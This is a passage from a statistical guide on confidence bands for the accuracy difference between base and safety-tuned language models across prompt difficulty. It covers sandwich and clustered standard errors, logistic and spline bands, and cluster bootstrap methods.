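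Long and Ervin also advise against testing for unequal variance first and correcting only if the test is significant. With 250 or more observations, they found that the correction did very little harm when the variance was constant. There is little reason to run the test on paired 0/1 scores, because the variance formula already implies that the variance will probably change.

The band is then d̂(x) plus or minus c times the sandwich standard error. The argument that produced c still works because it needs only the variances and covariance of the two coefficients, and the sandwich formula estimates all three. But the result is no longer exact, because paired differences of −1, 0 and 1 are not normal, and a sandwich estimate does not follow the chi-squared distribution that the derivation requires. As the number of prompts grows, the coefficients become approximately normal and the sandwich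 estimate approaches the true variance, so the correct constant approaches 2.448. This is close enough to 2.451 that the choice doesn't matter here.

The approximation is less reliable when disagreements are rare. Among the 100 easiest prompts in the example, the models' scores would differ on only three or four, so the estimated variance there depends heavily on chance. Long and Ervin's simulations are encouraging, but they concern tests of single coefficients, not whole bands. *Simultaneous Inference on All Linear Combinations of Means with Heteroscedastic Errors* (Yan and Su, 2011) proposes a replacement for Scheffé's classical intervals, which fail to control the family-wise error rate when variances are unequal. *Linear regression* (Wilcox, 2017) develops bands for a fitted line that allow for unequal variance and can also use estimators less sensitive to outliers.

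### Weighting and repeated sampling

Sandwich standard errors measure the noise correctly but do not reduce it. Weighted least squares can reduce it by giving noisy prompts less influence on the line. Each prompt's weight is 1/v(xᵢ), so the easiest prompts in the example would count 15 times as much as the hardest. If the developer knew v(x) exactly, the standard error would fall from 0.0190 to 0.0150 at the easy end and from 0.0303 to 0.0280 at the hard end.

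Long and Ervin consider weighting practical when the variance depends on a few unknown quantities, and impractical when its form is unknown. Paired 0/1 scores are a favourable case because the developer can estimate the variance by fitting a smooth curve to the disagreement rate and subtracting the squared fitted difference. Using each prompt's own squared residual instead would be a mistake, because the two models get the same score on 84% of the prompts, so most residuals are close to zero and some prompts would receive enormous weights.

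Weighting is also riskier if the true difference is not a straight line. The weighted line follows the easy prompts closely and may be far off on the hard ones, where the developer most wants to know about losses. A gain of 8% at the hard end probably doesn't justify that risk. A developer who uses weights should still compute sandwich standard errors, in case the estimated variances are wrong.

Repeated sampling is often more effective. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so part of the variance comes from the model's randomness. Wang calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. If each model answers every prompt K times and the developer averages the scores, the prediction variance shrinks to 1/K of its original size, while the data variance stays the same.

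Wang usually measured more prediction noise than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on software engineering tasks, the ratio was about a sixth. A safety-tuned model and its base are also closely related, so the potential benefit is large.

Suppose data noise has half the standard error of prediction noise at every difficulty. Prediction noise then makes up 80% of the variance. With five answers per prompt, the variance falls to 0.20 + 0.80/5 = 36% of its original value, and every standard error falls by 40%.

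| Method | Standard error at x = 0 | At x = 5 | At x = 10 | Loss certified above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common formula | 0.0253 | 0.0126 | 0.0253 | 4.15 |
| Sandwich | 0.0190 | 0.0126 | 0.0303 | 3.79 |
| Weighted, with v(x) known | 0.0150 | 0.0126 | 0.0280 | 3.72 |
| Sandwich, five answers per prompt | 0.0114 | 0.0076 | 0.0182 | 3.09 |

All four rows assume the same fitted line and leave out d(x)². Averaging also brings the paired differences closer to a normal distribution, because they can take fractional values between −1 and 1. The developer could get the same precision from about 2,800 prompts with one answer each as from 1,000 prompts with five each. That would take fewer answers in total, so new prompts are the better choice if they are easy to write and grade.

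When a model answers with a single word or letter, Miller recommends using the probability it assigns to the correct one, which removes the prediction noise without repeated sampling. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because that can change the model's accuracy and may only turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging cannot reduce. Wang observed such a shift on a test of code understanding, where data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

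The developer has to average the five answers to each prompt before fitting the line, so that each prompt still counts once. Treating the 5,000 answers as separate prompts would make the standard errors too small, because the five answers to one prompt share whatever makes that prompt unusual.

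## Base and chat models across human difficulty, where the curve is not a line

The 1,000-prompt example assumed that the difference between the models changes at a constant rate. The closest data for checking that assumption are in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The study covers 32 language models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project.

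The study includes the exact base models of nine tuned models. Six of the tuned models are BLOOM models, which BigScience trained to follow instructions but gave no safety training. The other three are LLaMA-2 chat models, which Meta trained with both human feedback and safety examples. Only the LLaMA-2 pairs compare a base model with a safety-tuned one, and they can't separate the effect of the safety examples from the rest of the tuning.

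### Difficulty as people see it

| Domain | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Finding the largest city within a given distance | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Multiple-choice science | 1,544 | People's ratings |
| Transforming text and data | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing |

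Zhou and colleagues surveyed people to convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97. Most respondents were not experts, so some domains cover only part of the scale. For example, the three sample questions about cities all score above 91. An evaluator should therefore fit a separate curve for each domain, over the difficulties that occur in it.

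Each model answered every question in 15 wordings, which gave about 4.2 million answers. Zhou and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal, an evasion or text that does not answer the question). They sorted the questions in each domain into 30 equal bins by difficulty and plotted the share of each outcome. A bin holds about 105 addition questions but only about 24 text transformations. The effective sample size in a bin is less than 15 times the number of questions, because answers to the same question are correlated.

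Tuned models were correct more often than base models. They also avoided far fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. Avoidance did not rise reliably with difficulty, so the models were not selectively avoiding the questions they were likely to get wrong.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues report nearly error-free performance only for GPT-4 on easier science questions.

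These results come from bin averages, rank correlations and summary scores. A simultaneous confidence band for each pair of LLaMA-2 base and chat models would also show at which difficulties tuning changed accuracy.

The models date from 2020 to 2023 and are several generations old. In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found similar failures in four newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

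*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that almost every model it tested still made mistakes on almost every simple benchmark after the researchers removed faulty questions, although those questions had caused most of the apparent errors in most of the original benchmarks. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports results for instructions about the number of words in an answer. On a stricter measure of reliability across similar prompts, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88%, and that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%. Neither study shows what safety tuning does to a current model at each difficulty. Only the design of the 2024 study and the shape of its curves carry over.

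### What a straight line does to a curved difference

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe the relation between difficulty and success in the 2024 data as a standard logistic shape. Accuracy stays high on easy questions, drops through the middle of the difficulty range and levels off at a low value on hard ones. The difference between two such curves has the hump shape mentioned earlier.

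The following example is constructed. The log-odds of a correct answer are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. They are 0 when p is 50% and 4 when p is 98.2%. Suppose the log-odds are

base model: 4 − 0.8x

tuned model: 3.5 − 0.8x

for difficulties x from 0 to 10. Tuning costs 1.1 points of accuracy at x = 0, 12.2 points at x = 5 and 0.7 points at x = 10.

When prompts are spread evenly over the range, the least-squares line shows, on average, a loss of 7.0 points at x = 0 and 5.1 points at x = 10. The table shows 95% bands centered on that line. They use sandwich standard errors and assume that the two models' errors are independent among prompts of the same difficulty.

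| Difficulty | True loss (points) | Fitted line | Band, 1,000 prompts | Band, 4,000 prompts | Band, 16,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 0.7 to 13.3 | 3.8 to 10.1 | 5.4 to 8.6 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 2.2 to 9.8 | 4.1 to 7.9 | 5.1 to 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 5.1 | −0.5 to 10.6 | 2.3 to 7.8 | 3.7 to 6.4 |

With 4,000 prompts, the developer would announce a loss of at least 3.8 points on the easiest prompts, more than three times the true loss, and would underestimate the loss on prompts of medium difficulty. More data makes the developer more confident in both mistakes. The band excludes the true loss at x = 0 about 43% of the time with 1,000 prompts and about 98% of the time with 4,000. Sandwich standard errors don't prevent this, because they measure how much the fitted line would vary between benchmarks, not how far the average fitted line is from the truth.

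A test for a squared term would detect the bend in about 73% of benchmarks with 1,000 prompts and in nearly all of those with 4,000. But adding the squared term to the model is a poor repair. The best-fitting parabola is too low at both ends, and at x = 10 it shows a gain of 3 points. With 16,000 prompts and a Scheffé constant of 2.80 for three coefficients, its band would certify a gain of nearly 1 point on the hardest prompts, where the tuned model is worse.

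Lu and Kuriki found the same problem in a simulation with curves that needed five coefficients. When they fitted only three, the coverage of a nominal 95% band fell to 79% for moderately large differences between the curves and to 0% for the largest. With five coefficients, coverage was 95%. Extra coefficients barely reduced coverage, but with ten the band was about 60% wider on average than with five.

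### A band for the difference in log-odds

If each model's log-odds follow a straight line, so does their difference:

δ(x) = (a_T − a_B) + (b_T − b_B)·x

where a is the intercept and b the slope, for the tuned model (T) and the base model (B). The developer fits a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, to each model's scores and subtracts one line from the other.

The estimated difference has only two sources of random error, its height and its slope, so the rotating-arrow argument applies again. The band is δ̂(x) plus or minus c times its standard error. In large samples, c is 2.45 for the whole line. This value comes from a chi-squared distribution instead of an F distribution because logistic regression has no separate σ to estimate.

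The standard error of the difference again has to account for the covariance from shared prompts. The sandwich method can estimate this covariance. For each prompt, the developer multiplies the base model's residual (its score minus its fitted probability) by the tuned model's residual. If both models tend to fail unexpectedly on the same prompts, these products are mostly positive and the standard error shrinks.

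In the constructed example, with 4,000 prompts and independent errors, the band for δ runs on average from −0.92 to −0.08 at x = 0, from −0.66 to −0.34 at x = 5 and from −0.96 to −0.04 at x = 10. It contains the true value of −0.5 and excludes zero at every difficulty. Because lower log-odds mean lower accuracy, the band also shows that the tuned model is less accurate at every difficulty, though it does not give the size of the loss in percentage points.

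Kerns (2016), in *Confidence Bands for the Logistic and Probit Regression Models Over Intervals*, calculates smaller constants for limited ranges. In an example with 576 tests of whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, the constant falls from 2.447 for all doses to 2.344 for a wide range and 2.206 for a narrower range of low doses. In her simulations for a single curve, a nominal 95% band missed the true curve only about 2% of the time with 25 observations and 4% to 5% of the time with 150, so it was wider than necessary in small samples. Sun, Loader and McCormick (2000), in *Confidence bands in generalized linear models*, develop corrections to the large-sample formula for logistic regression and related models. As with the straight-line band, the large-sample approximation is less accurate where informative results are rare, such as on easy prompts that a model nearly always gets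 right.

### Why a band in percentage points needs four coefficients

To state the loss in points, the developer converts both fitted lines to probabilities and subtracts. For small errors,

error in d̂(x) ≈ v_T(x)·(error in tuned log-odds) − v_B(x)·(error in base log-odds)

where v(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)) is the rate at which a change in log-odds changes the probability. If v_T and v_B were equal, only the difference between the two lines would matter. But in the example v_T is 1.6 times v_B at x = 0 and only 0.6 times v_B at x = 10. The errors in both intercepts and both slopes therefore matter separately.

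Scheffé's method for four coefficients gives a large-sample constant of 3.08, which is larger than necessary because the difference curve uses only one combination of the four errors at each x. Simulation gives a smaller constant. It works as it does for several covariates, except that each draw contains errors in all four coefficients, and the developer finds the largest standardized error in the difference in probability.

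The constant in the example is about 2.5. With this constant and 4,000 prompts, the band for the loss runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points at x = 0, from 8.3 to 16.2 at x = 5, and from 0.04 to 1.4 at x = 10. With the Scheffé constant, the band would include zero at both x = 0 and x = 10.

The band is so narrow at the ends because the logistic model assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as prompts get easier and 0% as they get harder. Zhou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt both assumptions. Accuracy on easy questions may level off well below 100%, because the language model is unreliable or some answer keys are wrong. On hard questions with four options, guessing keeps accuracy near 25%.

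A more realistic model adds a floor and a ceiling. The developer can fix the floor at 25% for multiple-choice questions but usually has to estimate the ceiling, which takes many easy prompts. If both models have an estimated floor and ceiling, the difference depends on eight coefficients and the Scheffé constant rises to 3.94, which makes simulation even more worthwhile.

### The scale has to be chosen first

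In the constructed example, tuning subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds at every difficulty. A developer could correctly report that tuning did equal damage everywhere, measured in log-odds, or that it did the most damage on prompts of medium difficulty, measured in probability. The two reports differ because a given change in log-odds moves the probability most when the probability is near 50%.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, states a general form of this problem. If a treatment and a second factor both affect an outcome, the treatment's effect must vary with the second factor when measured as a difference, a ratio, or both. Similarly, *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of why people believe repeated statements, notes that two effects that add up on either the probability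 or the log-odds scale can appear to influence each other on the other scale.

Percentage points are better for measuring how many more wrong answers users will receive, while log-odds are more useful for checking whether tuning shifted performance uniformly. Log-odds also reveal changes that look negligible in percentage points. At x = 0, for example, the error rate rises by only 1.1 points, from 1.8% to 2.9%, but a user who relies on the model for easy work sees about 60% more mistakes. The developer should choose the scale before looking at the results. Otherwise, someone can pick whichever scale supports their claim about whether the damage was uniform.

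### Splines and their bias

When no simple formula describes the curves, the developer can fit a spline to the paired differences. A spline is a series of polynomial curves joined smoothly at points called knots. It is a weighted sum of known functions, so least squares and sandwich standard errors work as before. The developer then finds the critical constant for the sup-t band by simulation.

*Longitudinal modeling of age-dependent latent traits with generalized additive latent and mixed models* (2021) uses this kind of constant for curves that follow abilities across the lifespan. It also explains that the usual spline intervals are not a substitute because their coverage is close to 95% only as an average over the range, so they can be too narrow in one place and too wide in another.

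As a real example of a difference curve, Lu and Kuriki compare the weights of three strains of mice from 2 to 20 weeks of age, using a spline with five coefficients for each strain. Their 95% constant is 3.26, because the guarantee covers every comparison among the three strains. The band shows that mice with half an X chromosome from another strain differ in weight from ordinary laboratory mice after about week 14. For mice with a different chromosome 17, it shows no clear difference.

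Lu and Kuriki chose the five-coefficient spline because it scored best on two standard criteria, and then treated it as correct. The band's 95% coverage level does not account for their having used the data to choose the spline. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing the knots in advance, perhaps using more than seem necessary, and accepting a wider band.

Most software instead uses many knots and penalizes bending. The penalty keeps the curve from following the noise, but it also flattens real features. On a hump-shaped loss, it lowers the peak and raises the sides, so the band is centered on the wrong curve. Averaging over neighboring prompts has a similar effect. In the constructed example, the largest loss is 12.4 points, at x = 4.7, but averaging over prompts within 2 units of that difficulty would give 10.3.

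In one simulation in *Inference for penalized spline regression* (2017), intervals that should have contained the true curve 95% of the time did so only 65% of the time at the worst point. Removing the penalty brought coverage close to 95% but made the estimates noisier. The paper proposes keeping a small fraction of the penalty when calculating the intervals. Other options are to estimate the bias and subtract it, or to allow for it in the band itself, as Sun and Loader (1994) do in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Linear Regression and Smoothing*.

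For a developer with a few thousand prompts, a lightly penalized or unpenalized spline is probably the safest default. If it agrees with the logistic model, the logistic band is more precise. If they disagree at the easy end, the logistic model's assumed ceiling is the first thing to check.

### Correct, avoidant and incorrect answers

A band for correctness counts evasive and wrong answers as the same failure. In a constructed example, the base model answers 30% of hard prompts correctly, avoids 50% and gets 20% wrong, while the tuned model also answers 30% correctly but avoids 10% and gets 60% wrong. Even a perfect estimate of the difference in correctness would be zero, although the tuned model gives users three times as many wrong answers.

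The three shares always add up to 100%, so the three differences add up to zero and any two curves determine the third. The best two to use are probably correctness and incorrectness. Each needs its own band, and the overall error rate has to cover both bands. For two straight lines in large samples, giving each band a 2.5% error rate raises the constant from 2.45 to 2.72. Simulating both curves together gives a slightly smaller constant because the two estimates are correlated.

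Developers often combine the outcomes into one score, such as one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong answer. The paired difference then ranges from −2 to 2, and a single band is enough. But the result depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which might be much higher for a medical service than for a trivia game. The developer therefore has to choose the penalty before the analysis or use a band that covers every possible penalty.

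Tuning also changes how models avoid questions. Zhou and colleagues found that base models often did so by producing text that could not count as an answer, while tuned models more often said that they did not know. Some of the increase in wrong answers may therefore come from models learning to answer in the expected form rather than becoming less cautious. A developer can check this by grading unusable text separately from deliberate avoidance. Measuring refusals of harmful requests requires different prompts.

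Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge as a measurable trait. Success suffers when a model has too much of it and guesses when it should hold back, or has too little and stays silent when it should answer. They therefore model success as the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve, which gives a hump. An ordinary logistic regression can only rise or only fall, so it could not fit this hump, for the same reason that a straight line cannot fit the difference curve.

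### Annotated demand levels

Expected human failure puts all kinds of difficulty on one axis. A question can be hard because it needs specialist knowledge, several steps of logic or close attention to a long text, and tuning might affect only one of these. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) separates these kinds of difficulty with 18 scales. Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For example, a puzzle about someone's false belief might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

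Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues then plotted the success of 15 models against the level of each demand, and they call the results characteristic curves. Subtracting a base model's curve from its tuned version's would give a difference curve for each demand. A Bonferroni correction across the 18 bands, one per scale, raises the large-sample constant for straight lines in log-odds from 2.45 to 3.43.

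The annotations don't depend on any model's score, so they are suitable for comparing a model with its base. If a developer instead labeled prompts "easy" when the base model got them right, some would get that label because of lucky guesses. The tuned model would then tend to look worse on easy prompts and better on hard ones even if tuning had changed nothing.

The levels are not evenly spaced, however. The original design assumed that each step up a scale divides the share of people who can answer by 10. Romero and colleagues checked this against human results from school assessments, reasoning tests and other sources. They estimated that a step divides the share by about 32 for volume (the amount of material in the question), about 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension, which means that higher comprehension levels were hardly more difficult for people.

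These figures are rough. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the world population's success rate from the results of particular groups. When they tested the method on groups within a dataset, its estimates correlated with the real results at above 0.92 on one set of reasoning tests, but only at about 0.5 to 0.7 on an international school assessment. Still, the scales differ enough that slopes per level are not comparable between them.

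The spacing of the difficulty levels affects the fitted curve but not the models' answers. A difference that follows a straight line on one version of the axis bends if part of the axis is stretched. The simplest way to avoid this is to treat the levels as separate groups and compute the average paired difference in each. For a scale with six levels, Bonferroni gives a constant of 2.64. The resulting claims, such as a loss at levels 3 and 4, don't depend on the spacing.

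One question can make several demands at once, so a loss that appears on the attention scale may come from the volume of text instead. A regression that includes several demands can help separate their effects. *Construction of Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Multiple Logistic Regression Models over Restricted Regions* (2016) covers demands with linear effects on the log-odds. For curved effects, *Simultaneous inference for additive regression* (Kim and Choi, 2026) constructs bias-corrected bands for models that add up a separate smooth curve for each covariate. Neither method can separate two demands that almost always rise together in the benchmark, so the developer would have to add prompts in which only one is high.

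## Shared exam questions, where prompts are not independent

The classical band also assumes that prompts are independent. A benchmark with 1,000 questions about 50 passages usually contains less information than 1,000 unrelated questions, so a band that ignores the grouping is too narrow.

Exam benchmarks have a natural grouping by subject. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. Two of the models, Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, are tuned versions of two others, Yi-6B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The tuning taught them to follow instructions in general, so the study is useful for its treatment of shared questions but provides little evidence about safety training.

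### Which differences survived

Mandujano Reyes models the score of model m on question i, which belongs to subject c, as

s(i, m) = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i + e(i, m)

Here μ is the overall average and α_m is the amount by which model m is better or worse than average. The terms u_c and δ_i describe how easy the subject and the question are, and e(i, m) is everything else. The subject and question terms are random effects, which means that the analyst treats them as draws from a population of subjects and questions. For two models A and B, the difference on one question is

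s(i, A) − s(i, B) = α_A − α_B + e(i, A) − e(i, B)

The easiness of the question and of the subject cancels out.

To measure how often this kind of comparison produces false claims, Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one false claim of a difference in 19.2% of simulations. The rate would have been 26.5% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%, and a single F test of whether all four models were equal had a rate of 5.2%.

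On the real questions, accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, whether or not the test paired answers by question. Three pairs remained significant after the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. Only two of these were also significant under the random-effects model, because the P-value for Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B was 0.0034 and the cutoff was 0.0033. The published standard errors suggest that, if answers had not been paired, only the largest gap would have remained significant after correction.

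That largest gap is between Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and its base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. The tuned model scored 5.3 points lower, about four times the typical standard error of 1.28 points for a pair. Yi-6B-Chat scored 1.8 points above its base, Yi-6B, which could easily be noise.

The study compares averages and does not measure difficulty. If someone rated the questions and found difficulty spread evenly, a 95% band for a straight line would extend about 3.1 points either side of the fitted difference at medium difficulty and 6.3 points for the easiest and hardest questions. Researchers could then conclude from the band that the Mistral model had a loss on questions of medium difficulty. They could conclude the same for the easiest or hardest questions only if the fitted loss there was more than 6.3 points.

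These figures treat the paired differences as independent, and so does the random-effects model. Its subject term u_c cancels in the difference because it is the same for every language model, so the random-effects model cannot represent tuning that does more damage in chemistry than in law. If tuning does affect subjects differently, the differences within a subject are correlated and the standard errors are too small.

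### Paired and clustered standard errors

Miller gives formulas that allow for this kind of correlation. Let dᵢ be the paired difference on question i, d̄ the average difference and n the number of questions. The paired standard error of d̄ is

SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When the questions come in clusters, the formula becomes

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n)·√( Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

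The two inner sums run over all pairs of questions in the same cluster, including each question paired with itself. The formula omits products between clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent. An analyst can compute the result quickly by adding up the deviations in each cluster, squaring each total and summing the squares. Deviations with mixed signs mostly cancel before the squaring, while deviations that all have the same sign produce a large squared total.

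For a single model's average score s̄, Miller adds the products to the ordinary variance:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²)·Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

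The same idea extends to a difference curve. The clustered version of the sandwich formula is

estimated variance = Σ_c ( Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ )²

where wᵢ and eᵢ are the weights and residuals from the 1,000-prompt example, and the inner sum covers the prompts in cluster c. If every cluster contains one prompt, this is the ordinary sandwich formula.

### The design effect

A simple calculation shows how much precision clustering costs. Suppose that each cluster has m prompts, that the paired differences all have variance v, and that any two in the same cluster have correlation r. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

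mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv·[1 + (m − 1)r]

If the prompts were independent, the variance of a cluster's total would be mv. The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect in survey sampling. Because the clusters are independent of one another, the variance of the overall average grows by the same factor, and the standard error grows by its square root. A benchmark of n prompts is therefore as precise as one with n/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent prompts. Adding prompts to existing clusters has a limited benefit, since a cluster can never provide more precision than 1/r independent prompts.

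The correlation depends on what the prompts have in common. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for maths problems made from templates by changing names and numbers, and for programming tasks from the same code repository. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests knowledge of industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each rule. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) has the most closely related prompts, since a model judges the same item ten times.

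| What the prompts share | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository | 0.03 | Qiu |
| A passage in DROP | about 0.54 | calculated from Miller's ratio |
| A maths template | 0.74 | Qiu |
| A maintenance rule | 0.87 to 0.91 | *DiagnosticIQ* |
| The whole item, judged repeatedly | 0.50 to 0.93 | *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* |

With the correlations in the last row, ten judgments carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the maintenance questions, the design effect is about 40, which widens an interval of ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

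A tiny correlation can also matter if the clusters are large. The full MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, or about 859 per subject, so a correlation of only 0.001 would raise the variance by 86%. Kotawala checked whether the benchmark was large enough to reliably detect gaps the size of the nine between neighbours in its top ten. Treating the questions as independent, Kotawala found it too small for four of the nine. Allowing for clustering by subject made it too small for six, and the two extra comparisons would each have needed more than three times as many questions.

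Most of the correlations in the table describe the scores of one model, but a difference curve depends on the correlation between paired differences. That correlation may be lower, because a passage that confuses both models has little effect on the difference between them. It may also be higher, for example if a safety-tuned model refuses to discuss a toxicology passage and so loses every question on it that the base model got right. Tests of safety behaviour often have large clusters too, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give only about as much information as 294 independent ones.

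### Fifty clusters of twenty prompts

Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the constructed example come in 50 clusters of 20, with r = 0.1 and the same variance at every difficulty. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and its square root is 1.70. If every standard error grows by that factor, the certified loss begins at x = 5.59 instead of 4.15. On the hardest prompts, the developer can claim a loss of at least 1.4 points instead of 5.8.

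The factor of 1.70 applies at every difficulty only if all 20 prompts in a cluster are equally difficult. Usually, some clusters are harder than others but each also contains a range of difficulties, so clustering affects the line's height and slope differently.

The height of the line at x = 5 is an average, so its variance grows by the full design effect. The slope depends on the contrast between hard and easy prompts. If a cluster has prompts of every difficulty, an error shared by the whole cluster moves both ends of the line together and doesn't change the slope. In the extreme case where every cluster covers the full range evenly, the variance of the slope falls to 1 − r = 0.9 times its value under independence.

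| Arrangement of the 1,000 prompts | Standard error at x = 5 | At x = 10 | Loss certified above | Smallest loss at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0126 | 0.0253 | 4.15 | 5.8 points |
| 50 clusters, each at one difficulty | 0.0215 | 0.0431 | 5.59 | 1.4 points |
| 50 clusters, each covering the full range | 0.0215 | 0.0299 | 5.54 | 4.7 points |

The arrangement heavily affects the claim about the hardest prompts but barely affects where the certified region starts, because that point is close to the middle of the range. In general, the variance of the slope is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)·r·r_x, where r_x is the correlation between the difficulties of two prompts in the same cluster. A benchmark built around passages can therefore estimate the slope more precisely if it includes both easy and hard questions about each passage.

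Including difficulty in the statistical model can also lower r. When Qiu accounted for the difficulty of the programming tasks, the correlation within repositories fell from 0.034 to 0.012, so tasks from one repository were alike partly because they were similarly hard. For a fitted curve, the relevant correlation is the one between residuals. If that correlation still varies with difficulty, for example because a tuned model refuses whole groups of advanced chemistry questions but almost no elementary ones, a single design effect can't describe it.

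### Resampling whole clusters

A bootstrap avoids the need to estimate r at all. It reuses the answers that the models have already given, and it works for splines and logistic curves as well as straight lines. The steps for a sup-t band are:

1. Fit the difference curve to all the paired differences, and evaluate it on a fine grid, such as 101 difficulties from 0 to 10.
2. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the benchmark. Some clusters will appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the prompts in each drawn cluster, together with both models' answers.
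3. Refit the difference curve to this resample with the same method and the same knots, and evaluate it on the grid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the refitted values at each grid point is the standard error there.
5. For each resample, find the deviation of the refitted curve from the original curve at every grid point, and divide it by the standard error at that point. Record the largest absolute value.
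6. Use the 95% quantile of the recorded values as the critical constant. Multiply it by the standard errors to get the half-width of the band.

Drawing single prompts in step 2 would lose the correlation within clusters and usually make the band too narrow. Resampling each model's answers separately would lose the pairing and usually make the band too wide. For a straight line and many clusters, the constant is roughly 2.4, close to the theoretical value for a limited range.

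*A Time-Varying and Covariate-Dependent Correlation Model for Multivariate Longitudinal Studies* (2026) uses a more thorough version for data on people measured several times. It resamples people, keeping each person's measurements together, and then runs a second bootstrap inside each resample to get more reliable standard errors. This multiplies the computing time, but the total is manageable when each step only refits a curve to 1,000 numbers. Chandrahas's *evalci* library can already resample whole clusters for an average score, but a developer would have to add code to fit the curve and find its largest deviation.

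### When there are only 14 clusters

The bootstrap uses the benchmark's clusters to estimate how much clusters vary, so it becomes unreliable when there are few of them. A resample of 14 subjects contains about nine distinct subjects on average, and the standard errors tend to be too small.

Qiu measured the effect with sets of 100 maths problems, all answered by the same small model. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool of problems.

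| Composition of the 100 problems | Interval that ignores clusters | Bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 51% | 85% |

For sets of 40 programming tasks, the bootstrap's coverage was 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because every resample is identical. These intervals are for a single average, and accurate coverage is harder to achieve with a band for a whole curve.

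One partial remedy is to use a larger critical constant. A common rule sets the degrees of freedom to the number of clusters minus one. With 14 subjects, this gives 13 degrees of freedom and raises the Working-Hotelling constant for a straight line from 2.45 to 2.76. The larger constant does not help if the standard errors are badly wrong.

Another remedy is to estimate r from other data. Qiu estimated it from a separate set of problems, or from ten earlier systems' results on the same programming tasks, and then widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on maths problems that came from few templates, and to 94% or 95% on programming tasks from few repositories. A developer could estimate the correlation between paired differences from earlier rounds of safety training, if the new round is likely to affect clusters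 similarly. That is a strong assumption when the new round targets a new kind of harm.

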